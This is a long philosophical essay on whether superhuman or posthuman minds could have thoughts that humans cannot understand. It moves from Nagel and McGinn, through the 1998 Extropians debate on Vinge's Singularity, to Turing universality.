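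Nagel thinks we can meaningfully say that there may be things we could never conceive of. He expects opponents to object that saying this requires general ideas such as "something exists" or "something is true", and that these ideas apply only to the kinds of thing we can conceive of. Nagel thinks they apply more widely. A nine-year-old who said, "There are facts about numbers that none of us will ever understand," would be saying something true, and she would know what she meant.

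This example applies the squid argument to creatures that can speak. The squid had no language, asked no questions and did not notice that it was missing anything, so any of these could explain its ignorance of research grants. The nine-year-olds have language and can ask questions, and an adult could tell them that they had missed something, but they still would not understand what it was. Language and curiosity therefore do not guarantee that a mind can understand everything.

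However, Nagel's example assumes that the nine-year-olds' limits are permanent. A person with a mental age of nine would plausibly never learn general relativity in a normal lifetime with a normal teacher, but nobody has tested whether she would still fail after a thousand years with unlimited notebooks and patient help. If she would eventually succeed, she is limited only by resources, and the comparison gives us no reason to suspect that any truths are closed to us. Nagel shows that truths might be closed to a mind with language, but he doesn't show that any are closed to ours.

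Edward thinks Nagel has not really answered Davidson. In his view, Nagel explains why it is natural to believe in truths beyond our reach, but doesn't discuss Davidson's reason for denying them, his appeal to Tarski. But I doubt Davidson's supporters would find Nagel's example of the nine-year-olds so easy to dismiss.

A philosopher among the nine-year-olds could repeat Davidson's argument word for word, so if it proved that we could understand every truth, it would also prove that they could.

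Edward's own defence of Davidson avoids this problem. He imagines a child who knows how to play chess and watches a game in which one player resigns. The players show her on the board how the opponent could have forced checkmate in four moves, but she cannot follow. Tests show that she will never be able to follow such explanations, except in fairly simple positions. Yet the explanation uses only concepts she has, such as "king" and "move". So a person's language can express a truth that she cannot understand. Davidson can therefore say that our language could express everything a superior being knows, while admitting that we might not understand the sentences.

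If this reading of Davidson is right, his argument allows for incomprehensible minds and rules out only one explanation for them, which is that they have a language ours cannot match.

The child's failure also looks more like a resource limit than like closure. Suppose the losing player has three legal replies to each of the first three moves. The game could then go 27 ways, and the child could play through them all in an afternoon, checking that each ended in mate. With thirty replies each time, there would be 27,000 ways, which would take her 450 hours at a minute each. After checking every step, she would know that the mate was forced, though she might still not see it as the players do.

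### McGinn on consciousness

McGinn went further than Nagel by naming a question he thought humans could not answer: how the brain produces consciousness. He defined a mind as closed to a property or theory if its ways of forming concepts cannot give it an understanding of that property or theory. A property closed to us may still be real and even ordinary, just as electrons exist although monkeys presumably cannot form the concept of one.

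He assumes that consciousness has a natural explanation, as life does. Some property of the brain, which he calls P, must account for consciousness, because otherwise consciousness would be a miracle. Humans have two ways to look for P, examining their own experience and examining the brain.

Examining our own experience shows us what pain feels like or how yellow looks, but not how these experiences depend on the brain. However carefully someone attends to a headache, she will not discover what about her neurons makes it hurt.

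Examining the brain shows us things with a shape and a place. McGinn invites his readers to imagine seeing something in a brain that would make it clear why its owner is conscious, and predicts that they will fail. He accepts that scientists often infer things they cannot see, but thinks this will not help. In his view, we form ideas of unseen things by extending what we observe, as when we think of molecules as very small objects of a familiar kind. We need only more physical properties to explain physical observations of the brain. Those observations would never require us to introduce consciousness, and so would never require us to introduce whatever explains it.

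McGinn concludes that P is closed to us. He finds this reassuring, because the mystery then comes from our minds rather than from anything strange in nature. The true theory might even be simple. Closer to Truth's *McGinn's Ultimate Mystery* quotes a passage from 2000 in which he still held that human intelligence would never explain the bond between mind and brain. The philosopher Owen Flanagan nicknamed people with such views "the new mysterians", after the rock group Question Mark and the Mysterians.

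McGinn distinguishes *relative* closure, where some other kind of mind could solve the problem, from *absolute* closure, where no possible mind could. Arithmetic is only relatively closed to armadillos, since humans can do it. He leaves open which kind applies to consciousness, but he says that more intelligence of the human sort would not be enough to explain it. Our descendants could have enormous frontal lobes and still fail if they formed their concepts from perception and introspection. To succeed, a mind might have to think about brains and experiences without relying on perception or introspection, as we do when we think about numbers.

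So a mind could far exceed us in practically every field and still share our blind spots. A mind could also understand consciousness without being much cleverer than we are, if it formed concepts differently.

The weakest part of McGinn's argument is that he takes the two sources of evidence separately. A scientist can ask a volunteer what she sees while recording her brain activity, and look for a theory that explains both records together. Because these data include what she experiences, his claim that explaining purely physical data never requires consciousness does not apply to them. McGinn could reply that the scientist's concepts will still come from perception or introspection, and that neither kind can connect the brain to experience, but he would then be assuming what he set out to show. His rule that new concepts resemble what we observe is also doubtful, since curved space-time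 is not just a larger or smaller version of something people see.

### Asking a question without being able to answer it

Daniel Dennett objected to the comparison with animals because a monkey cannot understand questions about electrons, let alone the answers, so electrons do not puzzle it. Humans understand questions about consciousness and free will well enough to be puzzled by them. If animals are our only examples of minds with such limits, we have no example of a creature that can ask a question but cannot understand the answer.

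McGinn's paper gives an example of a mind that can ask a question it cannot answer. This mind can form ideas only by copying what it has perceived, as the eighteenth-century philosopher David Hume believed human minds do. It could observe that a gas at constant volume exerts more pressure when it is hotter, and wonder why. It could never find out, because the explanation involves molecules, which it cannot perceive and so cannot conceive of. McGinn adds that children can often appreciate a problem whose solution is beyond them, at least for a while.

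His imagined mind shows that being able to ask a question does not guarantee being able to answer it. But it is imaginary, and real children grow up, so Dennett is still right that nobody has produced an actual creature in this position. McGinn himself mentions that John Locke thought humans were in it. Locke believed that our ideas of matter depend so closely on our senses that the true science of matter would always be beyond us. McGinn concedes that physics seems to have proved Locke wrong.

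Dennett's point also covers only the questions we can ask, because any list of questions that puzzle humans leaves out the ones we cannot pose. If some levels of reality bear no relation to anything we wonder about, we can infer little about them from our success with the questions on the list. We could still be in the monkey's position with respect to those levels.

### Finding the truth and finding it intuitive

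Vlerick and Boudry argue against McGinn by distinguishing a theory's fit with the world from a mind's grasp of it. They define *representational closure* as a mind's inability, even in principle, to produce the true theory of something, and *psychological closure* as its inability to grasp that theory intuitively. A mathematician, for example, can handle infinity in equations while struggling to imagine endless space.

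McGinn claims representational closure, but according to Vlerick and Boudry his evidence concerns only psychological closure. He describes how baffled we are and how strange every proposed solution seems, but people have felt the same about theories that turned out to be true. Vlerick and Boudry quote the philosopher Robert McCauley, who points out that it was once just as counterintuitive that the earth moves, that invisible organisms can kill people, and that solid objects are mostly empty space. They also complain, as Dennett did in a 1991 review, that McGinn pays almost no attention to what scientists have learned about the brain.

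This criticism is fair to much of McGinn's case. For example, he asks us to imagine a property of the brain that would remove the mystery, but our failure to imagine one shows at most that the answer would not feel satisfying. The criticism is less fair to his argument about how we form concepts. That argument fails for other reasons, but if it worked, we could never state the true theory at all, however willing we were to accept a strange one.

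Boudry and colleagues add that humans have ways of getting past their intuitions. Besides instruments and mathematics, they emphasise metaphor and analogy, which let people understand strange things in terms of familiar ones. McGinn's own account of molecules as tiny objects is an example. People can combine these aids in new ways with no obvious limit, so Boudry and colleagues think it is premature to say where human inquiry will stop.

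Vlerick and Boudry are right that it is premature to conclude that some questions are closed to human minds, but an endless supply of new tools might still leave some things out of reach, just as the endless series of even numbers leaves out seven. They show that McGinn's argument fails, but they acknowledge that they have not proved that the human mind can understand everything.

### The closure arguments that survive

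It remains possible that some truths are closed to human minds. Davidson does not rule this out, since on Edward's reading he can accept truths that we will never understand. Chomsky, Fodor and Nagel give good reasons not to assume that human minds can understand everything, but none of them shows that a particular truth is closed to us or says how likely that is.

McGinn also makes a narrower argument that holds up fairly well. He claims that people can form the concept of an experience only if they can have experiences of that kind. A man born blind cannot know what it is like to see red, and humans cannot know what it is like for a bat to perceive a moth by echo. McGinn takes this as a counterexample to the idea that a rational mind can extend its reason to every concept. Defenders of a unique threshold believe something close to that idea.

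Tools and mathematics help less here. Zoologists can measure a bat's calls and predict its flight, but this does not seem to tell them what echolocation is like for the bat. Some philosophers reject this argument because they think a complete description leaves nothing out. If it does leave something out, the obstacle has little to do with intelligence, since the bat knows something about its own experience that no physicist does.

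For minds more advanced than ours, the argument would mainly affect whether we could understand why they act as they do. Suppose that a posthuman arranged much of its life around a kind of experience unknown to humans. We might discover what it was seeking and how it got it, and even predict how much it would give up for another hour. We would still not know why the experience appealed to it. Similarly, someone who had never tasted anything could run a restaurant by studying the bills, without knowing why customers enjoyed the food.

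### Roden on posthumans

The philosopher David Roden considers such beings in *Speculative Posthumanism and The Disconnection Thesis*. His *disconnection thesis* is that posthumans might be cognitively inaccessible to humans, or might live by values that can't be measured against ours. For example, they might not experience themselves as lasting individuals. Roden argues that this would make it hard to judge their lives by human ethical theories, which assume that such individuals exist.

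They might also have given up language. Roden imagines a technology that replaces it with another way of representing things and communicating. Its users might lose the ability to hold beliefs that a sentence can express, and gain abilities for which we have no concept. Davidson's method could hardly be applied to them, since it begins with the sentences that a speaker holds true.

Roden replies that Davidson's argument shows at most that posthumans would be interpretable in principle, not that *we* could interpret them. The couple with the mortgage can interpret each other, which is enough to make their noises a language even if the crow can't understand them. A society of posthumans could likewise be fully intelligible to its own members but not to us.

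However, Roden does not believe in permanent limits on human thought. He regards people as parts of a larger system that includes their tools and culture, and thinks new cognitive technology could in principle let them understand what they could not before. He finds only one kind of limit plausible, the limits that physical law places on such technology. Posthumans might still become incomprehensible to humans for historical reasons, if the two groups developed apart and humans never acquired the means to understand them. Humans would then be limited by a lack of resources, possibly forever.

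He also doubts that we could predict what posthumans would be like. Doing so might take simulations so powerful that running them would itself bring posthumans into existence. He concludes that anyone who wants to understand and evaluate posthuman life has an interest in creating posthumans or becoming one. He prefers becoming one, because that would give us some say in what posthumans are like.

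That conclusion is hard to accept as it stands, since people can have good reasons to avoid an irreversible change they do not understand. It also depends on who counts as "us". A woman who became posthuman might remember her earlier life and say that she now understood what had once baffled her. Roden would conclude that the barrier was never permanent, but by Nagel's standard her case would show nothing about human minds, because her mind would no longer be human.

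## The 1990s debate on whether posthumans could be understood

Roden would rather become posthuman than wait to meet a posthuman. Many people outside academic philosophy already shared that hope in the 1990s, when they argued at conferences and on email lists about minds they expected to see in their lifetimes. They cared more about what anyone could say in advance about those minds than about whether there was some truth humans could never understand.

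### Vinge's opaque wall

Much of the argument was about *Vernor Vinge on the Singularity* (Vinge, 1993). Vinge, a mathematician at San Diego State University who also wrote science fiction, predicted that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end soon afterwards. He called this event the *Singularity*, a point at which our old models of the world would stop working.

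He thought the course of events after that point would become unknowable. He had met the problem while writing science fiction. Writers who seriously tried to work out what technology might do had once placed posthuman civilisations millions of years in the future. Now their most careful extrapolations led, within decades, to something they could not imagine, and they felt "an opaque wall across the future". Even a story about an empire within our own solar system had become hard to write, because whoever built the empire would probably no longer be human.

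Earlier inventions had not produced such a wall. The mathematician John von Neumann had spoken of a coming "singularity" in the 1950s, but Vinge thought he meant ordinary progress that kept accelerating. Without superhuman minds, Vinge expected only a glut of technical riches that people would never properly absorb. He compared the arrival of such minds to the rise of humans. Natural selection tests a design by whether the animals that have it survive. Humans can ask "what if?" in their heads, which solves many problems thousands of times faster. He thought machines that ran such simulations much faster still would take us as far from our human past as humans are from the lower animals.

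That comparison is about speed, and a difference in speed alone would impose only a resource limit on us. A mind that worked like a human one but a million times faster would do a year's thinking in about 32 seconds. Nobody could keep up with it, but a person who had its notes could still follow any one page. Vinge called such a mind only "weakly" superhuman. To suggest what "strong" superhumanity might be, he imagined a dog's mind running at very high speed, and doubted that a thousand years of a dog's life would produce any human insight.

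Vinge's example of a sped-up dog mind shows that minds can differ in more than speed. It doesn't show that there is another such difference between humans and more advanced minds. Vinge argued for that by analogy with animals, as people who use the squid analogy do, and his argument is no stronger than theirs.

Vinge wrote that strongly superhuman minds would exchange thoughts far faster than speech allows, copy and merge pieces of themselves, and expand or shrink their self-awareness to suit the problem. If such a mind split into forty for an afternoon, and one of the forty then absorbed what the others had learned, it would be unclear whether it had used them or whether they had died. Vinge thought that our ideas of good and evil would not fit these cases because they assume separate, unchanging minds.

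Yet he described all this in ordinary English that isn't hard to follow. If something about the forty minds would baffle us, it is probably why they acted as they did, because we usually explain an action by what somebody wanted.

### Whether any prediction is better than another

Five years later, members of the Extropians email list, a forum for people who hoped to overcome human limits through technology, were still arguing about Vinge's wall. In July 1998 Dan Clemmensen claimed that nobody could assign a probability to anything a superintelligence might do, unless the laws of physics ruled it out. The economist Robin Hanson disagreed, replying in *Re: The Singularity* (1998) that Clemmensen probably couldn't think of how to calculate the temperature of a black hole either, but that other people could. Clemmensen answered that he could look up that method or ask an expert, and he evidently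 thought there was no such expert on superintelligence.

Hanson then offered his own paper, which derived mathematical predictions about one aspect of posthuman behaviour. In another message headed *Re: The Singularity*, Clemmensen (1998) called the paper well reasoned but objected that it started from "reasonable but unsupported assumptions" about how a superintelligence would work and what would motivate it.

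Every prediction needs assumptions, but some need very few. If there are many superintelligences and only some copy themselves, most will eventually be copiers, whatever either kind wants or thinks about. This requires only that copies resemble their originals and that nothing destroys the copiers faster than they multiply. The prediction does not cover a single superintelligence with no rivals, so Clemmensen's complaint still applies to that case.

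### Sullivan and Leitl on what counts as a superintelligence

On 22 July another member, Damien Sullivan, wrote that he had trouble believing in a superintelligence "we can't understand at all". He could accept a mind that moved too fast for us, or one that combined the talents of Einstein, Bach and Darwin, but he rejected the "magical" kind, whose thoughts would be beyond us in principle.

Eugene Leitl (1998), also in *Re: The Singularity*, had the opposite difficulty. He wrote that if he could understand a superintelligence to any meaningful extent, either it wouldn't be a superintelligence or he would be its peer. He added that insects represent infinitely more of the world than viroids, which are infectious scraps of genetic material simpler than any virus. He thought it presumptuous for a "bipedal ape" to assume that similar increases above its own level were impossible.

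Leitl's first point makes incomprehensibility part of the definition of a superintelligence, but a definition doesn't establish which minds are possible. A machine could surpass people in practically every field and still have thoughts that they could follow with enough time. It would be just as powerful even though Leitl's definition would exclude it.

Understanding someone doesn't make you their peer, since people can follow reasoning they could not have produced. Leitl would be right only if understanding a mind meant being able to reason as it does. His comparison with viroids is a good reason to expect minds more capable than ours, which Sullivan had already accepted, but it doesn't show that we could not understand them.

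Sullivan (1998), in a further message headed *Re: The Singularity*, suspected that the two men had different definitions. His own examples of superintelligences came from novels, and he described them as bigger and faster than us but understandable in principle and, eventually, in detail, though the detail might be out of date by the time we had it. He imagined an Intel 8086, a computer chip from the 1970s, trying to crack codes that a far more advanced chip changed every day. The old chip would eventually crack each code, but by then the code would be useless. In the terms used here, he was predicting a severe resource limit and denying closure.

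Leitl had also made the more modest claim that a superintelligence might obey some simple laws, but that people in 1998 had no way to tell. Sullivan replied that people in 1798 could not predict 1898, and people in 1898 could not predict 1998. Sullivan argued that science fiction writers don't need to be right about the future, but do need to be able to imagine one. Sullivan thought that people could imagine many possible futures, and might well come close to the real one without knowing which it was.

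That is less reassuring than it sounds. A list of every seven-digit number includes your dentist's phone number, but you couldn't use the list to find it. His examples from history also compare humans with other humans. A clever Londoner of 1798 would not have foreseen a credit card, but she could have learned to use one in an afternoon. She lacked evidence about the future rather than the ability to understand it, so we can learn little from her case about a future in which other kinds of mind make the important decisions.

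Sullivan was confident because he thought people could work through any computation by hand, given enough memory. He argued that if the computer could emulate him, he could emulate the computer.

### Hanson on the sciences of mind

Hanson (1998) joined the debate the same day with *Incomprehensible Minds*. He argued that if a superintelligence were as far beyond us as we are beyond ants, the sciences of mind must have failed terribly. Psychologists, neuroscientists, philosophers and computer scientists have developed many concepts for describing the minds of people, animals and machines. He thought we can use these concepts to imagine many kinds of possible minds and work out the strengths and weaknesses of each, when somebody might want to build it, and which kinds would win out in competition.

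Anyone who thinks superintelligence would be incomprehensible must believe that this work misses the most important concepts, and that people will soon create important beings that nobody can now imagine. Hanson found this hard to believe. He agreed that nobody could work out how all the minds in the zoo would affect one another, but he thought this meant only that our view of the future fades gradually into a "fog of possibilities", as it always has.

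He himself mentioned one piece of evidence, the complaint by older researchers that each new generation reinvents the same concepts under new names. This may happen because people have found most of the concepts worth having, or because minds like ours keep returning to the few concepts they can form. Both explanations predict the complaint, so it doesn't help us choose between them.

Experts have lacked important concepts before. For well over a thousand years, European physicians explained illness by an imbalance of four bodily fluids, and despite their rich vocabulary and long practice, they did not know that bacteria existed. Hanson's opponents could say that the sciences of mind are in a similar state, particularly since researchers have never had a mind more capable than a human one to study. Doctors did eventually learn about bacteria, though. The history of medicine makes it plausible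 that we lack important concepts now, but it gives no reason to think that we could never acquire them, which would have to be true for a superintelligence to be incomprehensible.

Hanson didn't claim to have proved his case. He admitted he had been "seduced" by how general human language and computation seem to be. People are slow and forgetful, but he thought that enough of them, given enough time, could understand almost anything important.

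### Finney on insects

Hal Finney, a programmer, had examined the insect comparison a day earlier, in the same message as the butterfly in the first section. People on the list liked to say that a posthuman would be to a human as a human is to an insect. By this comparison, people would understand nothing about posthumans, because insects understand nothing about people.

Finney replied that insects probably don't understand anything. They may not even be conscious, and might be better compared to industrial robots. If so, we can't infer from their failure to understand us how well understanding works on a more advanced mind.

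To make a fair comparison, Finney chose something insects can do, modelling the world, and asked whether they can still do it when people are involved. A butterfly finds flowers, avoids predators and rests when it needs to. Even if all this is blind instinct, evolution has given the butterfly a working model of its surroundings. The test is whether that model predicts human behaviour in the terms it already contains, and about as well as it predicts everything else.

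By that test, the butterfly that avoids people does rather well. Lice, fleas, ants and cockroaches have done even better, thriving alongside people for a very long time, often at people's expense. They predict only the tiny part of human behavior that they use.

Finney concluded that we might likewise predict some of what posthumans do, "at the level which we can understand", without coming close to appreciating their thoughts. He suggested that Hanson's reasoning from selection and evolution might be an example.

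Finney concedes a great deal to Vinge. He claims only that we could predict some posthuman behaviour, and prediction is the least demanding kind of understanding. He leaves open whether we could describe posthumans correctly, and accepts that their mental life may be far beyond anything we can imagine.

His test is also too generous to the insects, because it covers only what their models try to capture. The Xerces blue, a butterfly that lived on the sand dunes of San Francisco, presumably avoided large animals as well as other butterflies do. It died out in the 1940s, after people had built over most of the dunes. Their desire for houses mattered more to the butterfly than anything else about them, and its model could not represent that. Lice and cockroaches are on Finney's list because they survived. If we also count the insects that people have wiped out, predicting humans in one's own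 terms looks like a much less reliable way to live alongside people.

On the other hand, human concepts are far richer than an insect's. A louse's model of the world may cover little more than warmth, hair and blood. Ours includes energy, cost, deception and trade, and we can add to it by thinking, without waiting for evolution. If a posthuman wanted the land under our cities, we would have the concepts to describe what it was doing. So we could probably predict more about posthumans than insects can about us, but we can't tell from Finney's argument how much more, or whether we could predict what mattered most to us.

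### Vinge's milder claim

In September, Hanson tried to focus the debate, having noticed that conversations about the Singularity rarely stayed on one topic long enough to examine it. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, he explains that he invited 34 people to comment on Vinge's idea. Thirteen did, and Vinge replied to them. A two-week discussion followed on the Extropians list, and Hanson published fifteen of its messages, by Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998).

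Vinge was used to hearing that nobody could build a machine as intelligent as a human, but these commentators objected more often to his claim that superhumans would be unknowable. He responded by reducing his position to two claims. The first was that people could plausibly create superhuman intelligence if technical progress continued for a few more years. The second was that its existence would lead to forms of progress "qualitatively less understandable than advances of the past".

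"Less understandable" is much weaker than "unknowable". Quantum mechanics is arguably less understandable than the steam engine, and in a different way. So on a loose reading, what Vinge predicted had already happened by 1930, without superhuman minds. His prediction was new only if he meant a bigger difference than that, and he didn't specify how big in either statement.

He admitted that he had no "killer argument" against Hanson's view that a creature with human-level thought could understand higher levels at least in a general way. His intuition still favoured the strong version of his claim, but over the previous five or ten years he had found a more level-headed picture increasingly plausible, in which the self-aware part of a superhuman might be no deeper than a human mind. It would make decisions using results from a vast organisation of unconscious processes, like a person with extraordinarily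 good intuition.

Vinge thought we could imagine this fairly easily because it extends our own situation, in which we are aware of only a small part of what goes on in our minds. We could presumably talk to a superhuman of this kind and understand what it had decided and why. But we might not find out how it reached its judgments, and it might not find out either.

### Lorrey's receding horizon

Mike Lorrey, another list member, doubted that anyone would ever reach Vinge's wall. He argued that the Singularity is the limit of what a particular person can imagine about the future. As technology made people more intelligent, they would be able to imagine more, so the limit would move ahead of them and the Singularity would always lie in the future. They would also go on thinking of themselves as human.

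A real horizon behaves like this. Someone whose eyes are two metres above the sea can see about five kilometres, and from eight metres she can see about ten. But Lorrey also assumed, without giving a reason, that imagination would grow just fast enough to offset the acceleration of progress. If progress sped up more than imagination did, the horizon would get closer as people climbed.

He thought that such a limit already separated some people from the list's members. He wrote that these people found "our internet civilization" superhumanly incomprehensible, and that list members would see them as savages. The writer Damien Broderick joked that this must be why such people spoke in awe of "geeks" and "nerds". The example is weak as well as insulting. People who have never used the internet can learn to, so they lack experience rather than the right kind of mind.

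Vinge agreed that someone who became more than human would see the change as a horizon, but he still preferred his own word, "singularity". First, people had coped with earlier horizons because the human mind is flexible, whereas he expected this change to be more like the difference between a chimpanzee, or even a goldfish, and a human. Second, he doubted that the enhanced being would still be the same person. It would be odd to describe a four-cell embryo's growth into a child as the embryo's horizon receding, even though the child could be called an enhanced version of the embryo.

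Lorrey described someone who changes along with the technology, while Vinge was mostly concerned with people who stay as they are. What the person who changes can understand doesn't help those who stay the same. The question of whether humans could understand posthumans is about the people who stay the same, unless becoming posthuman counts as understanding posthumans.

### Firms and markets

Under the heading "Singularity: been there, done that", Sullivan argued that much of what people expected from superhuman minds had already happened. He had heard that no one person could fully understand a Boeing 747 or Excel. Firms build such things by linking thousands of people through language, writing, law and money. A human chief executive makes the final decision, but relies on more information processing than any one person could manage. In his account, the market had assembled a huge organisation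 to send people to the moon, then dissolved it when nobody could keep paying.

He expected direct links between brains to transform individual lives, but to change little above the level of the individual except efficiency. He conceded that a novelist might be unable to write about people who had dissolved into a "soup of thinking abilities", even if an economist noticed only a modest rise in national income.

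An aircraft is a poor example of something incomprehensible. Building one takes more knowledge than any one person has, but only because of a resource limit, as with the discovery of the Higgs boson. The engineer who designs the landing gear could in principle learn about the engines. Nobody knows whether a superintelligence's thinking would divide into pieces small enough for a person to learn.

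Markets are a better example because nobody designed them as a whole. In 2023, the political scientist Henry Farrell and the statistician Cosma Shalizi, whom Hanson had invited to comment in 1998, made an argument in The Economist much like Sullivan's. *Shoggoths amongst us* (Farrell, 2023) gives a longer version. Following the economist Friedrich Hayek, Farrell observes that a company that makes car batteries doesn't need to know how anyone mines lithium, only what lithium costs. The price sums up more knowledge than a single brain could hold. Farrell describes bureaucracies and democracies as similar systems, which people depend on but cannot grasp as a whole. He thinks the Singularity happened one or two centuries ago.

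The two authors add large language models to this family. *On Shoggothim* (Shalizi 2023) calls the models recent and still minor members of it. The title refers to the shoggoth, a shapeless monster in H. P. Lovecraft's horror stories that people online had adopted as a picture of these models. Shalizi points out that markets, corporations and states run on human beings, as well as taking in what human minds have produced.

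If markets are our best example of something beyond any one person's grasp, they are fairly encouraging. Nobody can list all the transactions that set the price of coffee, but many people can predict that a severe frost in Brazil will raise it, and explain why. Economists have useful concepts for markets as a whole, even though the details would overwhelm them. They also fail badly at times, as most did before the financial crisis of 2008.

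A market doesn't want anything, so comparing a superintelligence to one doesn't show whether we would understand the superintelligence's reasons. Farrell himself says that neither markets nor language models are intelligent or able to make their own choices. Corporations have something closer to goals, but the people who run them set those goals and can state them. A superintelligence might have reasons that no human has ever held.

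### What they agreed on and what they left open

Vinge and Hanson were closer to agreement by the end of the debate. Hanson wrote on 7 September that he was mostly satisfied that Vinge did not mean "unknowable" literally. He found it hard to object to the phrase "qualitatively less understandable", and accepted that future minds might think in ways radically different from ours. Vinge had never stopped speculating about what such minds would do, though he joked that he had no business doing so.

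Hanson now saw timing as the main issue. He wrote that most thoughtful people would agree that we can hardly envision what our descendants might become after a billion years of improvement. Vinge suggested that a similar change could take place within a few years of the first superhuman machines. Yudkowsky, a young writer on AI, argued that critics who accepted that the world would be unknowable to us in a million or a billion years had accepted the Singularity and only wanted it to happen at a comfortable speed.

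Comprehension would also depend on how fast minds advanced, since people would have more chance to develop and test new concepts if the change took a thousand years rather than a month.

Hanson was disappointed with the discussion. On 16 September he concluded that by "singularity" Vinge seemed to mean only that big changes would come once there were superhumans, and that Vinge wouldn't defend his views on how soon or how fast those changes would come. But in a later talk Vinge still called the far side of the Singularity unknowable, according to Brand's summary in *Vernor Vinge*. Another participant in the discussion, Mitchell Porter, announced that he had settled the matter by listing the possibilities and flipping a coin, and could confirm that a superintelligence would be fundamentally incomprehensible.

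Nobody in these exchanges showed whether an advanced mind would have thoughts that humans couldn't understand. Sullivan came closest to a general argument when he claimed that people can carry out any computation a machine can. But he also wrote that he had forgotten what the relevant proofs state and didn't know whether he could prove the opposing view inconsistent.

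## The argument from universal computation

The proofs that Sullivan could not recall in 1998 date from the 1930s, when logicians were trying to define exactly what a person can calculate by following rules. They led to the idea of a *universal* computer, which can carry out any computation that any other computer can, given enough time and memory. If human minds are universal in this sense, we could work through any thought that a more advanced mind could have, and we have already passed the only comprehensibility threshold. Hanson's trust in the generality of computation was a looser form of the same idea.

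### A clerk, a tape and a table of rules

In 1936 a computer was a person who worked through long calculations by rote. Thousands of them worked in business, government and research, and the British mathematician Alan Turing asked what their work consisted of. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Church-Turing Thesis* lists his assumptions. A human computer can tell apart only a finite number of symbols and can see only so many at once. Her next step depends on the symbols she sees and her state of mind, and only a finite number of such states matter.

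A *Turing machine* is an idealised version of this clerk. It has a tape of squares, a head that reads and writes one square at a time, and a finite table of rules. Each rule covers one combination of symbol and internal state, and specifies what to write, which way to move and which state to enter next. Suppose the tape holds a number in binary and the head starts at the rightmost digit. To add one, the machine writes 0 and moves left whenever the square holds a 1. When the square holds a 0 or is blank, it writes 1 and stops. Starting from 1011 (eleven), it changes the last two 1s to 0s and the 0 before them to a 1, leaving 1100 (twelve).

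This machine can only add one. But its table is a list of symbols, so someone could write the table on a tape too. Turing described a single *universal machine* that reads the table of any other Turing machine, together with the contents of that machine's tape. It looks up the rule for the current symbol and state, makes the change, records the new position and state, and looks up the next rule. It eventually produces whatever the other machine would have produced. This is *emulation*, carrying out another system's computation step by step, with or without understanding it. Ordinary computers rely on the same principle, which is why a laptop can do accounts and play chess without anyone rewiring it.

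Turing and the American logician Alonzo Church independently proposed the *Church-Turing thesis*. In Turing's version, a Turing machine can do anything that a person can do by an *effective method*. Such a method has a finite number of exact instructions, gives its result in a finite number of steps, needs only pencil and paper, and requires "no insight, intuition, or ingenuity" from the person following it. Turing thought that every argument for the thesis ultimately rested on intuition, though Saul Kripke and others have since argued that mathematicians can prove it. Whether or not it can be proved, the evidence for it is strong, because logicians have defined effective calculation in many very different ways and all of their definitions pick out the same set of functions.

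### BlooP, FlooP and GlooP

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter invented three programming languages in *Gödel, Escher, Bach* (1979) that show how much more a language can compute after one small change, and where such gains seem to stop. In the first, BlooP, a program may repeat a step only if it sets a maximum number of repetitions beforehand. Because of this limit, every BlooP program finishes, and BlooP can still multiply two numbers, sort a list or test whether a number is prime.

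For some tasks, nobody knows the maximum number of steps. One example is to start with any positive whole number, halve it if it is even or triple it and add one if it is odd, and repeat this with each result until reaching 1. Starting from 27, this takes 111 steps. Every number anyone has tried eventually reaches 1, but nobody has proved that they all do, so nobody can say in advance how many steps to allow. FlooP removes the restriction and lets a program run until it finds a result, which means that some FlooP programs never stop.

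A short proof shows that BlooP cannot compute everything that FlooP can. The BlooP programs that take one number and give back another can be listed and numbered 1, 2, 3 and so on. One task is to take a number *n*, run program *n* on *n* itself, and add one to the answer. A person or a FlooP program could do this, because every program on the list finishes. But no program on the list can. If program 57 could, for example, its answer for 57 would have to be one more than its answer for 57, which is impossible.

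GlooP is Hofstadter's name for a language that would be more powerful than FlooP, as FlooP is more powerful than BlooP. Repeating the trick with a list of FlooP programs doesn't lead to GlooP, because some FlooP program, say number 912, can already do the new task. Given the number 912, it starts running itself on 912, which starts another run, and so on for ever. It never gives an answer, so there is no contradiction. Repairing the trick would require removing from the list every program that sometimes fails to stop, and it follows from Turing's work that no program can reliably identify those. Nobody has found another way to get a more powerful language. To deny that there could be a GlooP is, in effect, to assert the Church-Turing thesis.

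People who believe in a unique threshold think that minds resemble these languages. In their view, one change took our ancestors over the threshold, and further improvements could add only speed and memory. The squid analogy gave no reason to think that humans had passed the last threshold rather than the first of several. For computation, at least, there is such a reason, because logicians have looked hard for a higher level and have a good explanation of why the obvious way to reach it fails.

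### Machines that could do more

Many writers have claimed more for Turing than he showed. Dennett once wrote that Turing had proved his universal machine could compute any function that a computer of any design could. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this a myth. Turing proved that his universal machine can compute whatever any other Turing machine can, and the Church-Turing thesis is about what a person working by rote can compute. Neither rules out a machine that can compute something such a person could not.

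One imaginary example is a machine that takes one second over its first step, half a second over its second, a quarter over its third, and so on, so that it would complete infinitely many steps in two seconds. To determine whether a program ever stops, it would write 0 on a square, run the program, and change the 0 to 1 if the program stopped. After two seconds the square would hold the right answer, which no Turing machine can find for every program.

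Nobody knows how to build such a machine. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Computational Theory of Mind*, though, some theorists think *hypercomputation* (computing what no Turing machine can) is physically possible, and philosophers still debate the question. A superintelligence capable of hypercomputation would be a real GlooP, unlike one that ran on any number of ordinary chips.

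### From universality to a unique threshold

The argument for a unique threshold goes as follows:

1. Thinking is computation, in every mind.
2. A human with enough paper and enough time can carry out any computation.
3. So a human can carry out any thought that another mind can.
4. So nothing that another mind understands is closed to humans in principle.

People sometimes cite the Church-Turing thesis in support of the first premise. Piccinini (2007) argues in *Computationalism, the Church–Turing Thesis, and the Church–Turing Fallacy* that the best-known arguments of this kind are unsound. In his view, the thesis "does nothing to support" the idea that minds compute, which is an empirical hypothesis. In 1985, the physicist David Deutsch proposed the stronger principle that a universal computer can perfectly simulate any finite physical system. The argument would then apply to every physical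 mind, but Deutsch's principle is a claim about physics that neither Turing nor Church made.

The first premise is much safer when the mind is a machine. If a superintelligence runs on ordinary computers, its thinking is a computation, whether or not human thinking is.

The second premise is secure provided "computation" means what a Turing machine can do. Turing modelled his machines on human clerks, so a clerk with enough paper can do whatever they do. She needs the paper because a brain's memory is finite, and some computations need more space than any brain has. Some need more than any real notebook has, but a shortage of paper counts here as a resource limit.

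The third step follows from the first two if "carrying out a thought" means performing the computation behind it. The last step equates carrying out a thought with understanding it, which nothing in the theory of computation supports.

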